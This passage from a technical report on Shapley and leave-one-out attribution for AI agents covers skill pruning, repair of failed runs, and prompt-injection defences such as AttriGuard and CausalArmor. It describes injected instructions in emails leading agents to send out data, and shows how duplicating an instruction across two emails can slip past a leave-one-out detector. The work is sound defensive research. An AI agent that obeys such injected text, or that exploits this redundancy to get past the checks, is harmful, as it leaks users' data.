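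Redundancy helps explain the result. In one pair of redundant instructions, deleting either one alone barely affected the score, but deleting both clearly lowered it. Leave-one-out gives both instructions a value near zero, so a developer who followed it would delete both. If the score measured harm instead, the developer would keep both because of the same near-zero values.

Li and colleagues also criticise leave-one-out because its scores don't add up to the skill's total benefit. On a spreadsheet benchmark, the benefit was 0.500, the Shapley values summed to 0.479 and the leave-one-out scores summed to −0.500. This mismatch is weak evidence against leave-one-out, because removal effects need not add up to the total benefit. In the data-theft example they sum to 3, and each is correct. The leave-one-out totals on all four benchmarks are multiples of 1/8, which suggests that each deletion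 was tested on only eight tasks. The Shapley estimates averaged results over 12 orders with eight tasks each, so part of their advantage may come from more data.

An editing model used the Shapley values to shorten the skills to 69% of their original length on average. Performance fell by 1.3 percentage points, which was within the noise. The shortened skills were compared only with the originals, so the result doesn't show how much the editor could have cut without the values.

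Attributions can also suggest what to upgrade. *Attribution-Based Analysis and Optimization of Modular Agentic Workflows* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later account of their experiments on planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules, presents ShapleyFlow, which uses Shapley values to recommend a host model for each module. Its recommendations outperformed strong agents that used one model throughout. This is a good use for an index, because nine models and four modules allow 6,561 combinations, while testing all 16 combinations of upgrades for each model takes at most 144 tests. But beating single-model agents doesn't show that Shapley values are better than a simpler rule, such as choosing the model that helps most when only that module is upgraded.

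Some methods called Shapley-based use removal effects instead. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) gives the Shapley formula for training teams of agents, then approximates each agent's credit as the team's reward with that agent minus the team's reward without it. For a task that needs three agents, this would give each one full credit instead of a third.

### Repairing failed runs

A developer can test a diagnosis by changing the suspected cause and running the agent again. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with failed runs of agent teams. It splits a run into attempts, each beginning with a new plan, and asks a language model what went wrong in each. It then edits the plan or an instruction where the error seems to be and reruns the rest three times. A diagnosis counts as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed.

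Of 234 diagnoses on research tasks, 49 were validated and 46 refuted. Another 16 led to some progress, and 123 were inconclusive, often because the agent did not follow the edited instruction. In one case, the agent was told to jump to the bottom of a web page but had no tool to do it. When the researchers added that tool and improved the handling of PDFs, three inconclusive cases became solvable. An attribution among the agent's existing capabilities could not have suggested adding a new one.

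With the edits, 17.6% of reruns succeeded on the two harder sets of research tasks, 27.5% on an easier set and 49.0% on mathematics problems. Some of these reruns might have succeeded without an edit, so Canale and Soulis compare each repair with a placebo.

Ma and colleagues also found that several different edits could each repair the same failure. This is expected when a run contains several attempts, because fixing any one of them makes the run succeed. As with data theft, there is then no unique answer to which step was to blame, and Ma and colleagues judged the human labels uncertain in 14 of the 29 cases they reviewed from an existing benchmark. A developer can still use a repair that works without deciding which step was to blame.

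### Defences that use attribution during a run

Two defences against prompt injection apply removal tests to single actions, and both were tested on harm. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, check every tool call that the host model proposes:

1. Another model rewrites the untrusted text the agent has read. It turns structured commands into prose and direct instructions into third-person statements, and weakens any reasons given for acting.
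2. The host model chooses its next action again, with the same past actions but the rewritten text.
3. The call goes ahead if the host model proposes an equivalent call again. Otherwise the system blocks it.

In this report's terms, this defence replaces untrusted text with a weaker version that keeps the information but has less power to direct the agent. It requires no Shapley values or interaction indices. In tests with four host models, none of the fixed attacks succeeded. Usefulness fell by about 3%, and the agents used about twice as many tokens. Attackers who knew the defence and could adapt to it succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against other leading defences.

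The method can't help when the user has authorised untrusted text to determine the action, for example by asking the agent to complete a to-do list that an attacker can edit. He et al. excluded such cases.

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, use leave-one-out scores to decide when to intervene. Before the agent takes a sensitive action, such as sending a message, their system scores the user's request and each untrusted passage:

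score(X) = log P(action | full context) − log P(action | context without X).

A smaller model estimates these probabilities. If an untrusted passage scores higher than the user's request, the system removes instructions from that passage, hides the agent's later reasoning and lets it choose again. The table shows the results with Gemini 3 Pro on DoomArena, a benchmark in which the attacker adapts to the conversation.

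| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Relative running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 73.6% | 1.00 |
| Repeating the user's request | 72.7% | 65.0% | 1.06 |
| PIGuard, a trained detector | 5.6% | 55.1% | 1.16 |
| CausalArmor | 3.7% | 71.0% | 1.38 |

The detector and CausalArmor prevent similar amounts of harm, but the detector reduces usefulness by about 18 points and CausalArmor by less than 3.

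Leave-one-out could fail here too if passages are redundant. Suppose an attacker puts the same instruction in two emails, and the agent sends the data with probability 0.9 if it reads at least one of them and 0.001 if it reads neither. Removing one email changes nothing, so each scores 0. Removing both gives a score of log(0.9/0.001), or about 6.8. If the user's request also scores about 0, the system might flag neither email. A stricter setting, which flags passages that score slightly below the request, would catch both but also clean more harmless text. Kim and colleagues report that their defence withstood attacks spread over several turns. They leave testing groups of passages to future work and cite Faith-Shap as one possible approach.

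*HARP* makes a broader comparison of five defences in a team of seven financial agents. It pairs each attacked run with a clean one and measures how far harm spreads beyond the component attacked. Defences that only changed the prompt preserved usefulness but left attack success high. Checking that the run's records were consistent reduced harm the most but sacrificed some usefulness. The worst attack depended on the measure. Compromising one agent spread harm the most relative to the initial damage, corrupting shared context succeeded most often, and attacks that persisted in memory had the largest malicious impact.

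None of these three defence studies used an interaction index to choose its intervention. The closest test of Shapley values on harm is Tang and colleagues' simulation study, in which replacing the highest-scoring actions reduced the risk with one host model but raised it with another.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large class of attribution methods can be no better than guessing at predicting what happens when an input changes. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

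- Completeness, which is efficiency under another name, measured from the model's average output over a chosen baseline.
- Linearity. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

Shapley values have both. The theorem also assumes that the feature has a continuous range of values, though the proof extends to features with more than a few distinct values. The baseline must include some values outside the range of changes the user cares about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, as neural networks can.

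Under these conditions, any test that uses only the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours of the model can do no better than a coin toss in the worst case, because its true positive and true negative rates sum to at most 1. The proof changes the model outside the range of interest, which can give the feature any attribution without changing the behaviour in question.

An attribution doesn't determine how much harm a partial restriction would prevent. Suppose harm is 0.5 when an agent's spending limit is $1,000 and 0 when it is $0. If the limit is the only player and $0 is the baseline, its attribution must be 0.5, whether the harm appears once the limit passes $50 or only once it passes $950. Cutting the limit to $900 would prevent none of the harm in the first case and all of it in the second.

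The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues found similar problems in practice. In tests on eight datasets, Shapley-based explanations performed about as well as guessing on most tasks, such as telling whether increasing a feature would raise the model's output. They also criticise a study of clinical trials that treated a Shapley value near zero as evidence that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

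The theorem does not apply directly to a capability that is only on or off, because it has no values in between. If an agent has only one such capability, efficiency makes its attribution equal to its removal effect. With several capabilities, the attribution also depends on other coalitions, so it can still be misleading in much the same way. For example, an agent with ten capabilities might cause harm if it has email or if it has all nine others. Email's Shapley value is then 0.9, but its removal effect is 0. If the harm instead requires all ten capabilities, email's Shapley value is 0.1, but its removal effect is 1.

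Shapley values are still better than guessing for capabilities that are either on or off. If no capability ever lowers harm, removing a capability with a Shapley value of zero from the full agent doesn't change the harm. The complete list of dividends, unlike one number per capability, determines the exact effect of every removal.

When a developer can run the agent without S, they can measure the effect of removing it instead of inferring it, so the theorem is no obstacle. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model directly. For a continuous feature, this can take many evaluations. In their example, checking whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark takes about 20,000. An on/off removal needs only two configurations, each run enough times to average out chance. The theorem matters more for continuous settings, or when a rerun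 is impossible, as with an old incident whose environment no longer exists.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a Lean-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. This limit could affect an attribution based on deployment records, but not one based on a full factorial experiment.

### Choosing between indices, removal tests and rules

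Indices are most useful when there are many capabilities and nobody knows which combinations are dangerous. Twenty capabilities form 190 pairs, so removing each pair in turn, with 104 runs per pair, would take 19,760 runs. If the average harm rate is 5%, a randomised experiment with 1,216 runs can estimate the average interaction of every pair with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The experiment can therefore detect large interactions between capabilities that no developer would have thought to test together.

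The signs of the interactions also suggest which capabilities to remove. In the agent with capabilities A to D, B and C have an average interaction of +0.45 because they work together, so removing either one breaks their route to harm. A is an alternative to B and C and has an interaction of −0.45 with each, so the developer should test removing A together with B or C. Safeguards can also produce negative interactions, so the developer should check the harm rates first.

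Removal tests are better when there are only a few candidates. They measure the effect of the change the developer would make to the agent in use, and the same runs can measure the loss of usefulness. In Liao and colleagues' audit, leave-one-out also predicted the effects of deletion better than interaction scores did. But a removal test measures only the harms that occur during it. An attacker who finds email blocked may look for another channel, so the developer should repeat the attacks against the modified agent and let the attacker adapt.

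Simple rules don't depend on test runs, which is a major advantage when harm is rare. If an agent causes harm in 0.1% of runs, a developer needs about 5,300 harmless runs after a removal to reach the confidence that 104 would give at a rate of 5%. Meta's Rule of Two needs no test runs, and it also covers attacks that nobody has tried yet. However, it makes some agents less useful by restricting them when they would never have caused harm. A rule also covers only the combinations its designers foresaw, which would probably not include the ordinary updates that caused harm together in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.
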